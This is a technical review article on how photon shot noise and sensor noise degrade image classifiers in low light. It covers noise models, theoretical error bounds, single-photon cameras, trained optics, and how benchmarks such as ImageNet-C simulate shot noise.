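# Robustness of image classifiers to low-light photon noise and its rarity in training data

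## How low light makes an image noisy, and how classifiers learn

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as breeds of dog or kinds of road vehicle. Classifiers make more errors on pictures of dimly lit scenes, partly because these pictures are noisy. Light arrives in discrete units, called photons, at random moments, so when a camera collects few of them, the brightness it records at each point depends partly on chance. People also take most of their photographs in good light, so the training data contain few dark, noisy examples, and ordinary training gives those few little weight. Researchers address both causes, through more sensitive cameras and changes to how classifiers train.

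Adding light is not always possible, because it can damage a sample under a microscope or carry a health risk in medical imaging, and cars and drones move too fast for a long exposure (Chen and Perona, 2016, *Seeing into Darkness*). Chen and Perona estimate that a pixel in a good 8-bit photograph collects between 10,000 and 100,000 photons, whereas some of the classifiers in later sections work with about one photon per pixel.

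### From scene to pixel value

A lens projects an image of the scene onto a sensor, which is a grid of light-sensitive cells called pixels. Each pixel collects photons from one small patch of the scene. Photons per pixel (ppp) is the average number of photons a pixel receives during the exposure. Gnanasambandam and Chan (2020), in *Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors*, prefer it to lux, the unit of illumination, because cameras with different apertures collect very different numbers of photons from the same dim scene. The Keck telescope's aperture is ten metres wide, for example, while an iPhone's is 4.5 millimetres. For a given camera in steady light, ppp is proportional to exposure time. Some papers report the photons that reach the pixel and others report those it detects, and on some sensors the two figures differ by a factor of two or more.

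Even a perfectly steady lamp does not deliver photons in a steady rhythm. Each photon arrives independently of the rest, and the number k that reaches a pixel in one exposure follows the Poisson distribution,

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the mean count. Take two neighbouring pixels that face the same evenly lit grey wall, with λ = 1. Each has a 37% chance of receiving no photon, a 37% chance of one, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of three or more. About seven times in ten the two pixels end up with different counts, although nothing in the scene distinguishes them. This variation is shot noise. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so a pixel with a mean of 100 photons has a standard deviation of 10, and a pixel with a mean of 10,000 has a standard deviation of 100. Bright areas carry more noise in absolute terms and much less in proportion to their brightness.

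The later steps appear in a camera-measurement standard from the European Machine Vision Association (EMVA, 2021). Each photon that reaches a pixel frees one electron with probability η, the pixel's quantum efficiency, and otherwise goes undetected. These random losses leave the electron count Poisson-distributed, with a smaller mean than the photon count. A pixel with η = 0.5 that receives two photons on average has the same electron-count statistics as a perfect pixel that receives one on average.

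Heat also frees electrons in the sensor. This dark current accumulates even with the lens cap on, in proportion to exposure time, and increases as the sensor warms. The number of thermal electrons also follows a Poisson distribution. A camera can subtract the average, but the fluctuation around it stays in the picture. Gnanasambandam and Chan give a dark current of more than 1 electron per pixel per second for conventional sensors and 0.068 for a prototype single-photon sensor, which can detect individual photons. At 1 electron per pixel per second, dark current adds an average of 0.03 electrons per pixel in a thirtieth of a second, which hardly matters, but 30 in half a minute.

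After the exposure, the electronics convert the charge to a voltage and amplify it, which adds a random error called read noise, measured in electrons. Unlike shot noise, read noise does not depend on the light level. Its usual model is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Gnanasambandam and Chan put σ above 2 electrons for a high-end conventional camera and at 0.25 electrons for the prototype. Some readout errors affect a whole row of pixels at once and appear as stripes. Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, model these errors as one random offset shared by every pixel in the row.

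Pixels also differ permanently in their dark signal and in how strongly they respond to the same light. These differences are commonly called fixed-pattern noise, a name EMVA considers misleading because the pattern stays the same from one exposure to the next. Averaging many exposures therefore does not remove it. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) argues that calibrating a whole sensor with one set of numbers neglects these pixel-level differences and reduces image quality in low light.

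Finally, a converter rounds the voltage to a whole number. The rounding error is small, with a variance of one twelfth of a squared step. The converter also clips values above its maximum to the maximum and values below zero to zero. This clipping distorts dark areas in particular, because read noise pushes the value of an unlit pixel below zero as often as above it. If the camera replaces every negative value with zero, only the upward errors remain. The formulas in *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise* (Azzari, Borges and Foi, 2018) imply that the average then rises by about 0.4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the read noise. With σ = 2 electrons, an unlit pixel would read 0.8 electrons on average.

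To prevent this, cameras add a constant, the black level, before digitisation, and software subtracts it afterwards. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, accordingly write a pixel value in a RAW image, the sensor's measurements before conversion into a viewable picture, as

y = g·x + b + ε

where x is the number of electrons, g the gain, b the black level and ε the read noise. In a dark picture a slightly wrong value of b does real damage. Software may brighten such a picture 100 to 200 times, Mohammadi and colleagues point out, and the error grows with it into a false tint in the shadows.

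### Signal against noise

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is a pixel's mean signal divided by the standard deviation of its noise. Let N be the mean number of electrons that light frees in the pixel, D the mean number of dark electrons and σ the read noise. Shot noise contributes a variance of N, the dark current D and the read noise σ². These sources are independent, so their variances add. Once the camera has subtracted the average dark signal, the mean is N, and therefore

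SNR = N / √(N + D + σ²)

The EMVA version also includes rounding error, which shrinks as the gain rises. In bright light, N far exceeds D + σ² and the SNR approaches √N, so four times the light doubles it. In very dim light, D + σ² dominates the denominator and the SNR falls in direct proportion to N. The table gives values for D = 0.

| Mean electrons N | SNR, no read noise | SNR, σ = 0.25 | SNR, σ = 2 |
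|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.15 | 2.67 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At one electron per pixel, cutting the read noise from 2 electrons to 0.25 more than doubles the SNR, from 0.45 to 0.97. At a hundred electrons, the SNR with σ = 2 is already 9.8, and shot noise prevents any sensor from exceeding 10. Lower read noise therefore helps much only in low light, and even there shot noise limits the SNR. By the same formula, a camera reaches an SNR of 1, which EMVA treats as the threshold of detection, at 2.6 electrons with σ = 2 and at 1.06 with σ = 0.25. The SNR of 256 that Chen and Perona associate with a clean 8-bit image requires 256², or about 65,000, photons.

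A picture can still be useful when the SNR is below 1 at every pixel, because neighbouring pixels often show the same surface and their sum is more reliable than any one of them. A hundred pixels with a mean of one electron each have a mean total of 100 electrons. The SNR of that total is 9.7 with σ = 0.25 but only 4.5 with σ = 2, because each pixel adds its own read noise to the sum. Summing pixels loses fine detail, which a classifier may or may not need.

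### The Poisson-Gaussian model

Most simulations of camera noise reduce this chain to shot noise and read noise. In the Poisson-Gaussian model, as Azzari and colleagues write it, the recorded value z of a pixel whose noise-free value is y is

z = a·p + n, with p ~ Poisson(y/a) and n ~ Gaussian(0, b)

Here a is the number of grey levels per electron, and b is the variance of the read noise, now in grey levels squared (b is unrelated to the black level). The mean of z is y, and its variance is ay + b, which increases linearly with brightness.

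Azzari and colleagues compared this with a real sensor of the kind used in phones. They photographed one scene 30 times under identical settings and computed the mean and variance of each pixel over the 30 shots. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the variance rose roughly linearly with the mean, from 0.0002 at a mean of 0.025 to 0.0014 at 0.3 and 0.0029 at 0.7. At 0.95 it dropped to 0.0024, because clipping at white had removed the largest upward errors. The darkest of these pixels had the smallest variance but also the worst SNR, about 1.8 compared with 13 at a mean of 0.7.

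Many programs simplify further by replacing the Poisson part with a Gaussian, which leaves a single Gaussian whose variance, ay + b, depends on the signal. *Exposure-Referred Signal-to-Noise Ratio for Digital Image Sensors* (2021) states that this replacement formally requires a mean count much greater than 1. Azzari and colleagues find the match fairly good at a mean of 5. Below that, it worsens quickly. A Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 assigns a 16% probability to negative photon counts, which are impossible, compared with about 1% when the mean and variance are both 5.

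Read noise makes the Gaussian approximation more accurate because it blurs the whole-number steps of the Poisson distribution and makes its shape less lopsided. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a Gaussian, is 1 for a pure Poisson count with mean 1. Adding read noise with σ = 2 lowers it to 0.09, but read noise with σ = 0.25 lowers it only to 0.91. The approximation is therefore least reliable for sensors with low read noise, which are the best suited to low light.

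The choice of noise model affects software that learns from simulated noise. *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021) cites earlier work in which the exact Poisson-Gaussian model led to better denoising (removing noise from a picture) than the Gaussian approximation did. Even the exact model is inadequate in very low light. Mohammadi and colleagues trained denoisers on increasingly detailed noise models and tested them on dark photographs from a Sony camera. Adding row noise and rounding error to the Poisson-Gaussian model improved the results, and adding a random error in the black level removed much, but not all, of the remaining colour cast. These results concern how restored pictures look, and a classifier might well tolerate a colour cast that a photographer would reject. Classifier benchmarks mostly use simpler noise formulas, described in a later section.

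### Single-photon pixels and the problem of motion

A conventional pixel accumulates charge for the whole exposure, and the camera then measures it once, which adds read noise once. In a single-photon avalanche diode (SPAD), a high voltage keeps the pixel on the verge of electrical breakdown, so a single photon sets off an avalanche of charge large enough to register directly as a digital 1. Goyal and Gupta (2021), in *Photon-Starved Scene Inference using Single Photon Cameras*, attribute the SPAD's minimal read noise to the lack of an analogue measurement. A quanta image sensor (QIS), which Gnanasambandam and Chan used in prototype form, reaches a similar sensitivity without avalanches, using very small pixels that turn one electron into a comparatively large voltage. A QIS can count several photons in one frame, whereas a SPAD registers only whether at least one arrived.

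The output of a SPAD camera is thus a stream of binary frames, with a 0 or a 1 at each pixel. Let r be the rate, the mean number of detections that the Poisson law predicts for one pixel in one frame, false ones from dark current included. The probability of no detection is e^(−r), so

P(pixel reads 1) = 1 − exp(−r)

At r = 0.1 the pixel reads 1 in 9.5% of frames, at r = 1 in 63% and at r = 3 in 95%. The response flattens as the light gets brighter because a second photon in the same frame doesn't change the reading. Software can correct for this. If a pixel read 1 in m of M frames, the best estimate of its rate is −ln(1 − m/M), which gives 0.99 for 63 ones in 100 frames. Subtracting the known dark rate leaves the part due to light.

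A single binary frame of a dim scene is little more than a scatter of dots, so it makes sense to add many together. *Fast Vision in the Dark* (Rodríguez-Martínez and Pérez del Pulgar, 2025) reports that SPAD cameras can record up to 100,000 frames per second. At that speed, the 256 frames for an 8-bit picture take under three milliseconds. Splitting an exposure this way barely lowers the SNR of a low-noise sensor. As with a hundred neighbouring pixels, a hundred frames with one electron each give an SNR of 9.7 at σ = 0.25, compared with 10 for one long exposure. For a conventional camera with σ = 2, the SNR would drop from 9.8 to 4.5.

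The estimate, however, assumes that a pixel's rate stays the same from frame to frame. When the camera or an object moves, light from one point of the scene lands on different pixels in successive frames, so the average mixes light from different points. If an object moves one pixel every ten frames, averaging 100 frames leaves a smear about ten pixels long. Averaging fewer frames shortens the smear but increases the noise. *Quanta Burst Photography* (2020) demonstrates this with a sequence of 2,000 binary frames. Aligning them in blocks of 100 left motion blur, while aligning them in blocks of 20 left more noise. Estimating the motion for each frame, and shifting the frames before merging them, removed the blur without adding noise. Goyal and Gupta object that such alignment requires heavy computation, and they ask how much a classifier can recognise from one or a few binary frames.

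Today's SPAD cameras also waste light. Rodríguez-Martínez and Pérez del Pulgar compared one with a conventional camera in a laboratory that imitates lighting near the Moon's poles. The SPAD camera kept more detail in dim light, often with shorter exposures, but the conventional camera matched or outperformed it in bright light and at long exposures. Only about 10% of each SPAD pixel's area responded to light, and the camera had no microlenses to focus light onto that area. Such losses can cancel the advantage of low read noise. In the table above, a pixel with σ = 2 that collects ten electrons has a higher SNR than a noiseless pixel that collects one.

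### What a classifier learns from

A neural-network classifier is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an image's pixel values as input and returns a probability for each category. Training requires images with known categories and a loss, which is a number for how wrong the output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct category. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The training program takes a small batch of images, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times.

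Ordinary training aims at the lowest average loss over all n training images:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights, xᵢ for an image and yᵢ for its category. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Every image counts equally, so each kind of image counts in proportion to its frequency. Suppose that 990 bright images have a loss of 0.1 each and 10 dark ones a loss of 2.3. The average is 0.122, and bringing the dark images all the way down to 0.1 would improve it by only 0.022. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Generalization against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization*, the paper that introduced the training method SharpDRO, describe the typical outcome as satisfactory average accuracy with large errors on severely corrupted images.

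A network with a low loss on its training images may still misclassify new ones. A large network has enough weights to fit accidental features of its training images, even the particular pattern of noise in each, that don't recur in new images. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on a separate test set, and the generalisation gap is how far this falls below accuracy on the training set. The gap is wider when there are few training examples. Huang and colleagues argue that scarce noisy images are scattered through the space of possible images, and that a new noisy image is likely to fall in one of the regions between them, where there are no training examples.

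Accuracy on a test set of new images can overstate how well a classifier will perform in use if those images come from the same source as the training set. Distribution shift means that the images a classifier meets in use differ systematically from those in training. Low light is a clear example because it changes the statistics of the pixel values but not the object in the picture. Gnanasambandam and Chan note that leading classifiers are trained and tested on well-lit images with at least tens of photons per pixel. Pais and colleagues, who study pedestrian detection in the dark, observe that very dark examples can be a small minority in a dataset or lie outside its range altogether. A training method can give more weight to rare images, but missing ones have to be collected or simulated.

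Training cannot eliminate all the errors caused by low light. A classifier trained and used only on images at one photon per pixel would face no distribution shift, but it would still make more errors than a classifier for bright images, because shot noise has destroyed part of the information. Methods that improve accuracy in low light reduce the errors caused by inadequate training, but they do not restore this information.

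This literature uses the Poisson distribution in two unrelated ways, and the meaning of "photon-limited" differs accordingly. In camera physics, the distribution describes the number of photons at one pixel in one exposure, and Azzari and colleagues use "photon-limited imaging" to mean pictures with so few photons that noise dominates. Huang and colleagues apply the distribution to a whole training set. Each image has a severity level for its corruption, whatever the type, and the levels follow a Poisson distribution across the set, so severe cases are rare. They motivate this with imaginary "noise photons" that each add to the damage, so more photons make a worse picture, the opposite of what happens in a camera. Results on such training sets are evidence about rare corruption, and they apply to dim light only to the extent that the corruption resembles it.

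## How many photons a classifier needs

Shot noise causes some classification errors that no amount of training can prevent. These errors are easiest to calculate when there are only two possible scenes and the mean photon count at every pixel is known for both. The best possible classification rule then follows directly from the Poisson distribution, so nothing has to be learned.

### Telling two known scenes apart

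Let λᵢ be the mean count at pixel i for scene A, μᵢ the mean for scene B, and kᵢ the count that the sensor records. Counts at different pixels are independent, so the probability of a whole picture is the product of the Poisson probabilities of its pixels. Dividing the product for A by the product for B cancels the factorials. The logarithm of the result is the log-likelihood ratio:

L = Σ kᵢ ln(λᵢ/μᵢ) − Σ (λᵢ − μᵢ)

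If the two scenes are equally likely beforehand, A is more probable when L is positive and B when L is negative. Choosing the more probable scene gives the lowest possible error rate. Each photon contributes separately to L. It adds ln 2, or 0.69, if it lands on a pixel twice as bright in A as in B, and nothing if the pixel is equally bright in both. The second sum accounts for overall brightness, since a low total count is evidence for the darker scene.

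The rule errs whenever the less probable scene is the true one. Its error rate is therefore half the sum, over all possible pictures, of the smaller of the two probabilities P_A and P_B. The smaller of two positive numbers never exceeds the square root of their product, which gives an upper bound on the error. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective of the Poisson Approximation via the Chen-Stein Method* (2012) includes a bound of this kind for distributions in general:

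error ≤ ½ Σ √(P_A · P_B)

For Poisson pixels the sum splits into one factor per pixel, as *Compressed sensing performance bounds under Poisson noise* (2009) shows line by line. The factor for a pixel with means λ and μ is

Σₖ (λμ)^(k/2) e^(−(λ+μ)/2) / k! = e^(√(λμ) − (λ+μ)/2) = e^(−½(√λ − √μ)²)

Multiplying the factors of all the pixels gives

error ≤ ½·exp(−½·Σ(√λᵢ − √μᵢ)²)

Doubling the exposure doubles every mean and therefore the exponent, so an upper bound of 5% drops to 0.5%. The same sum also gives a lower bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every classifier, regardless of its training, has an error rate of at least ¼·exp(−Σ(√λᵢ − √μᵢ)²).

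Suppose the scenes differ at 100 pixels. Half of these are 10% brighter than average in A and 10% darker in B, and the other half are the reverse. At an average of 1 ppp, the lowest possible error rate is about 16%, which lies between the two bounds of 9% and 30%. At 10 ppp it is about 0.08%. With half the contrast, reaching the same error rates would take about four times as much light, because (√λ − √μ)² grows with the square of λ − μ when that difference is small.

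The task is much easier if A and B light no pixels in common, because a single detected photon is then enough to identify the scene. Let t be the expected number of detected photons in the whole image, the same for both scenes. The program has to guess only when no photon is detected, which happens with probability e^(−t), and half of its guesses are wrong. The error rate is therefore exactly ½e^(−t), or 18.4% at t = 1 and 2.5% at t = 3. The upper bound gives the same values, because Σ(√λᵢ − √μᵢ)² equals 2t here. Three photons spread over a picture of 28 by 28 pixels come to less than 0.004 ppp.

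Dark current and stray light add false counts, which make a single photon less conclusive. If each pattern's pixels collect one false count on average, the error rate at t = 3 rises from 2.5% to 8.5%.

### Why natural classes need more light

A real category contains many scenes. People write the digit 4 in countless ways, so the probability of a picture given the class "4" is an average over all of them:

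P(k | class) = average over scenes s in the class of P(k | s)

A few photons may fit one person's handwritten 4 and another's 9 equally well. The closest pairs of scenes account for most of the errors, because the error falls exponentially with the difference between the scenes. The upper bound on the error is 0.3% for a pair whose Σ(√λᵢ − √μᵢ)² is 10 and 30% for a pair where it is 1.

Fischbacher and Sbaiz (2020), in *Single-Photon Image Classification*, calculated how accurately such classes can be identified from a single detected photon. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images, and assumed that the photon lands on each pixel with a probability proportional to the pixel's brightness. The best classifier uses a lookup table that lists, for each pixel, the digit that most often produces a photon there. Its accuracy on the test images is 22.96%,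 compared with 10% for random guessing, and no other classifier can exceed it because the table is optimal for those images. For FashionMNIST, a similar collection with ten types of clothing and accessories, the limit is 21.38%. Both limits are low because the classes overlap, whereas one photon is enough to distinguish two patterns that share no pixels.

### Stopping when the evidence suffices

Since some images need far more photons than others, a fixed exposure wastes light on the easy ones. Chen and Perona designed a classifier that works while the photons arrive and stops once it is sure enough. They call this scotopic classification, after the term for vision in the dark. At each time step, the program computes for every category c

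S_c = ln [P(c | counts so far) / P(not c | counts so far)]

The classifier keeps the shutter open until the largest S_c exceeds a threshold τ, then reports that category. If the probabilities are correct, the error rate is at most 1/(1 + e^τ), so a threshold of 4.6 limits it to 1%. The procedure comes from Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. For a choice between two simple hypotheses, no other procedure reaches the same accuracy sooner.

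The probabilities come from a neural network, WaldNet, which has to accept pictures of any exposure. An ordinary network expects a full exposure of length T. At an earlier time t, WaldNet multiplies the output of its first layer's weights by

α(t) = (T + t₀) / (t + t₀)

and adds a correction that also depends on t. Together these estimate what the first layer would have computed at full exposure. The constant t₀ expresses how strongly the network relies on its prior expectation of each pixel's brightness. Without it, the factor would be T/t, which becomes enormous when only a few photons have arrived. If the light level is unknown, a separate step estimates it from the brightest neighbourhoods in the picture.

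Chen and Perona simulated photon streams, with shot noise and a dark current of 3%, from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. WaldNet needed a median of less than 1 ppp to stay within 0.1 percentage points of its bright-light accuracy on MNIST. It needed about 20 ppp to stay within one percentage point on CIFAR-10. Their ppp refers to a pixel at full brightness, so the average over a picture is lower. CIFAR-10 pictures have 1,024 pixels in three colour channels and average about half of full brightness, so 20 ppp is roughly 30,000 photons per picture.

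Chen and Perona summarize the requirement as less than 0.1% of the photons in a conventional image, which they assume has 10,000 photons per pixel (ppp). The percentage depends on which light levels are compared. One ppp is 0.01% of 10,000, but the 20 ppp for CIFAR-10 is 0.2%. Their tests suggest that a classifier needs far fewer than 10,000 ppp, because a conventional network at 220 ppp matched one trained on 8-bit images. The 20 ppp for CIFAR-10 is about 90% less than 220 ppp.

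The medians also don't reflect how many photons the hard images needed. With a constant threshold, many CIFAR-10 decisions ran until the cut-off at 220 ppp, so the mean was much higher than the median. Still, choosing the exposure separately for each image often cut the median photon count to a third of what a fixed exposure required. These savings depend on a sensor with low read noise. Read noise of 0.22 electrons did no harm on MNIST and little on CIFAR-10, but 0.5 electrons reduced accuracy.

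### Training the light and the optics

WaldNet controls when to stop collecting photons, but not where they land. The error bound treats the means λᵢ and μᵢ as fixed, but a different lens or lamp would change them. In *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference*, Ma, Laydevant and colleagues (2026) trained the illumination together with the classifier. Their apparatus projects between 3 and 32 patterns of light onto an object, one at a time. For each pattern, a single detector collects all the light that passes through the object and registers either a click or nothing. If w is the pattern and x is the object's transparency at each point, the expected number of photons is λ = Σ wᵢxᵢ and, as in a SPAD pixel, the probability of a click is 1 − e^(−λ). A small neural network then classifies the object from the list of clicks.

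Training adjusts the patterns so that the clicks differ as much as possible between categories. The absence of a click is also evidence, which helps explain how so few photons can distinguish ten classes. But a click is all or nothing, so ordinary training cannot calculate how a slight change in a pattern would affect it. Ma and colleagues simulated random clicks during training and substituted e^(−λ) for the missing derivative. A version trained on average values instead of random clicks was less accurate at the lowest photon counts.

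On FashionMNIST, the apparatus reached 73% accuracy with an average of 4.9 detected photons per image, summed over all the patterns, and 82% with 17. These results come from 200 test images with 30 trials each. The method requires control over the lighting and an object that stays still while the patterns change. For scenes that supply their own light, Ma and colleagues simulated trained optics in front of the detectors, assuming coherent light such as a laser's. With these optics, recognising digits through a scattering optical fibre took about 10 photons for 90% accuracy, whereas classifying them from a direct image of the fibre's output took hundreds to exceed 50%.

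Fischbacher and Sbaiz's limit of 22.96% assumes that the detector records only which pixel the photon came through. But a photon also behaves as a wave that passes through every transparent part of the image at once, and suitable optics can make the parts of this wave interfere before detection. They trained such optics in simulation and raised the accuracy from one photon to at least 41.27% on MNIST and 36.14% on FashionMNIST.

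Darji, Kumar and Huang (2026), in *All-Optical Neural Network by First-Photon Detection*, tested this idea in an experiment with the digits 2, 4 and 7. They wrote each digit into the phase of a laser beam, which a camera looking directly at the image cannot see. In a crystal, a second beam converts photons to a new colour, most efficiently when their wave matches a trained pattern. Each digit has its own pattern, and the first converted photon that the detector registers determines the answer. With one detected photon, accuracy was 56.2% on 450 test images, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 41.3% in a simulation of a plain lens and camera. With ten detected photons, it rose to 69.7%. Far more photons than this pass through the image, because the crystal converts only a tiny fraction of the light and the detector registers about a tenth of what reaches it.

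*Quantum Compressed Sensing Enables Image Classification with a Single Photon* (2026) reports higher accuracy, 69.0% from one detection and 95.0% from four, using an optical measurement designed around the class labels. Accuracy also depends on the number of categories and how similar they look, so these figures alone do not show which optics work better.

Pairs of photons with related positions can help a classifier when background noise is stronger than the signal. Sohoni, Laydevant and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-low-light computer vision using trained photon correlations*, produced these pairs with a crystal that splits one photon into two. False detections don't come in such pairs, so a network can learn to tell them from the signal. Training also shaped the laser beam that feeds the crystal, which changes how the pairs are distributed.

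The task was to recognise silhouettes etched in a metal film, typically from ten camera frames. One setting produced about 162 detections per frame with no object in place, or roughly 0.3 per pixel over the central 23 by 23 pixels. Trained pairs improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points over ordinary laser light (the abstract gives 15) and by up to 10 over untrained pairs. They also cut the number of photons required by a factor of two to six, but the advantage disappeared in brighter light.

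The experiment did not train the ordinary laser light, so comparing it with the photon pairs does not isolate the effect of pairing. In a simulation with cell images, Sohoni and colleagues trained both kinds of light. At the lowest photon counts, ordinary light did better than pairs from a source like theirs, because it could be concentrated on a few informative pixels. Pairs did better once there were enough photons to reveal the correlations. Losing photons on the way to the camera weakens the method, since a pair is useful only if both photons arrive.

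### Predictions from a few binary frames

In *One Photon, Many Worlds*, Lee, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly uncertainty about a scene shrinks as a single-photon (SPAD) camera adds binary frames. They trained a generative model to restore frames removed from long simulated recordings. Given a few real frames, the model produces many different clean images that could have caused them. If a classifier assigns all of these images to one category, the frames are enough to determine the category.

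For handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues set the expected count at the brightest pixel to 0.01 photons per frame. Images generated from a single frame could show several different digits. By 20 frames most of the generated images showed the right digit, at least in the published examples, and by 250 frames average accuracy exceeded 99% on 1,000 test digits. It took more frames to determine the exact shape of the strokes than to identify the digit.

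The paper describes a "phase transition" between 20 and 50 frames across its tasks, beyond which accuracy improves little. The evidence for a common threshold is weak. Estimating the angle of a straight edge took about 100 frames at the same light level. Facial landmarks were mostly stable by 20 frames, but the faces were ten times brighter, so 20 frames of faces contained as much light per bright pixel as 200 frames of digits.

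The table compares MNIST results by total photons. Digits cover little of each image, so the average pixel is at about 13% of full brightness. This average allows a rough conversion from photons per pixel to total photons.

| Method | Photons at a fully bright pixel | Detected photons per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and Sbaiz, pixel position only (calculated limit) | – | 1 | 22.96% |
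| Ma and colleagues, trained illumination (experiment) | – | 8.6 | 86% |
| Ma and colleagues, trained illumination (experiment) | – | 29 | 97% |
| Chen and Perona, variable exposure (simulation) | under 1 | under about 120 | within 0.1 points of bright light |
| Lee and colleagues, 250 binary frames (simulation) | 2.5 | about 1,700 | above 99% |

Part of the difference arises because Lee and colleagues used dark digits on a bright background, so most of their photons came from blank areas. A low ppp can therefore go with a high total photon count, and the total is hard to interpret unless the size and content of the image are known.

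### Which errors training can remove

Many classifiers make more errors than photon noise makes unavoidable, and better training or processing can remove the excess. Chen and Perona found that a network trained at 220 photons per pixel did poorly on rescaled dim images, while networks trained at the light level of the test did much better on the same photon counts. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap with QR codes. A standard reader needed about 5,000 raw frames, but only about 100 when their model restored the picture first. The restored picture contained no more information about the scene than the 100 frames, but the model used knowledge of what QR codes look like, which the reader could not apply to noisy input.

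Simple processing can also help. In *Measurement-Adapted Eigentask Representations for Photon-Limited Optical Readout*, Chen, Sohoni and colleagues (2026) combined pixel values into features and kept those with the highest signal-to-noise ratio. Principal component analysis, the usual alternative, keeps the features that vary most, even if much of the variation is noise. The researchers tested their method on MNIST at about 33 and 696 detected photons per frame, and on silhouettes. It often outperformed the alternatives, by about 10 percentage points in the best case, which had few frames and many classes. The method helps because real classifiers learn from a limited number of noisy examples. An ideal classifier would gain nothing from it, since it would already use all the information in the pixel values.

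Once a classifier makes the best use of its photon counts, only better counts can reduce its errors. A brighter lamp, a wider aperture, a more efficient sensor or, if the scene stays still, a longer exposure increases the exponent in the error bound. Lower dark current and read noise make each detection more reliable, and trained optics or illumination direct photons to where the classes differ. None of these changes helps with a handwritten digit that is ambiguous even in full daylight.

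For photographs of natural objects, nobody knows how low the error rate can go at a given light level, because calculating that minimum requires the probability of every possible picture in each category. A trained network's error rate is only an upper estimate of it. If a new training method lowers the error rate at the same light level, some of the earlier errors were avoidable, but the remaining errors could be due to the training or to photon noise.

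## Simulating low light on standard image datasets

Most labelled photographs show well-lit scenes, so researchers testing or training classifiers on dim scenes usually simulate the noise in software. The simplest method adds random errors to a finished picture. The most realistic method starts from a sensor's RAW measurements and removes electrons at random. These methods can give different estimates of how many photons the same pixel would have collected.

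Part of the disagreement comes from how cameras store pictures. Before saving a picture, a camera brightens its darker tones, roughly by raising the light level to the power 1/2.2, with both light and stored value on a scale from 0 to 1. A grey pixel stored at 0.5 (128 on the usual scale of 0 to 255) therefore received only 0.5^2.2, or 22%, of the light of a white pixel. A simulation that ignores this display encoding gives the grey pixel more than twice as many photons as it should.

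### The ImageNet-C formula

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered test photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and shot noise, each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C is its counterpart for the small pictures of CIFAR-10. For shot noise, the program computes

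output = clip(Poisson(c·x) / c)

where x is the stored value of a pixel from 0 to 1, c is the expected count at a white pixel, and "clip" replaces anything above 1 with 1. The program makes a separate draw for each of the pixel's three colour values. The constants in the table come from an adapted copy of the benchmark's code in the software package YAMLE. "Grey count" is the expected count for each colour of the grey pixel. The last column for each dataset compares the standard deviation of the shot noise at that pixel, before clipping, with that of the benchmark's Gaussian noise.

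| Severity | ImageNet-C: c | Grey count | Shot / Gaussian | CIFAR-10-C: c | Grey count | Shot / Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 0.09 / 0.08 | 500 | 250 | 0.03 / 0.04 |
| 2 | 25 | 12.5 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 250 | 125 | 0.04 / 0.06 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 100 | 50 | 0.07 / 0.08 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.32 / 0.26 | 75 | 37.5 | 0.08 / 0.09 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.41 / 0.38 | 50 | 25 | 0.10 / 0.10 |

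At c = 3, the grey pixel has an expected count of 1.5. The count is 0 in 22% of draws, 1 in 33%, 2 in 25% and 3 or more in 19%. Dividing by 3 and clipping turns these counts into black, dark grey, light grey and white, so each colour channel can take only four values. Clipping also darkens bright areas, because it removes upward errors and leaves downward ones. A white pixel averages 0.78 instead of 1. ImageNet-C stores the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, which slightly alters the values again.

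The same severity number corresponds to very different amounts of noise in the two datasets. For a single pixel, the worst level of CIFAR-10-C is a little noisier than the mildest level of ImageNet-C. At that CIFAR-10-C level, a white pixel receives 50 photons, more than twice the 20 ppp at which Chen and Perona's classifier came within one percentage point of its bright-light accuracy on CIFAR-10. A whole ImageNet-C picture can nevertheless receive more photons than a CIFAR-10-C picture, because it has more pixels. A white ImageNet-C picture of 224 by 224 pixels at c = 3 has about 150,000 photons per colour, whereas a white CIFAR-10-C picture of 32 by 32 pixels at c = 50 has about 51,000. The code also has constants for images of 64 by 64 pixels, which range from 250 down to 15.

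NVIDIA offers the same calculation in its image-processing library, without mentioning the clipping step. The "factor" setting is the number of grey levels that each photon adds. On a scale of 0 to 255, the default of 20 corresponds to c = 12.75, close to severity 3 of ImageNet-C.

Dividing by c restores the picture's original brightness. A real camera can do something similar by amplifying its signal. Without amplification, a dim photograph is dark as well as noisy, and ImageNet-C tests only the noise.

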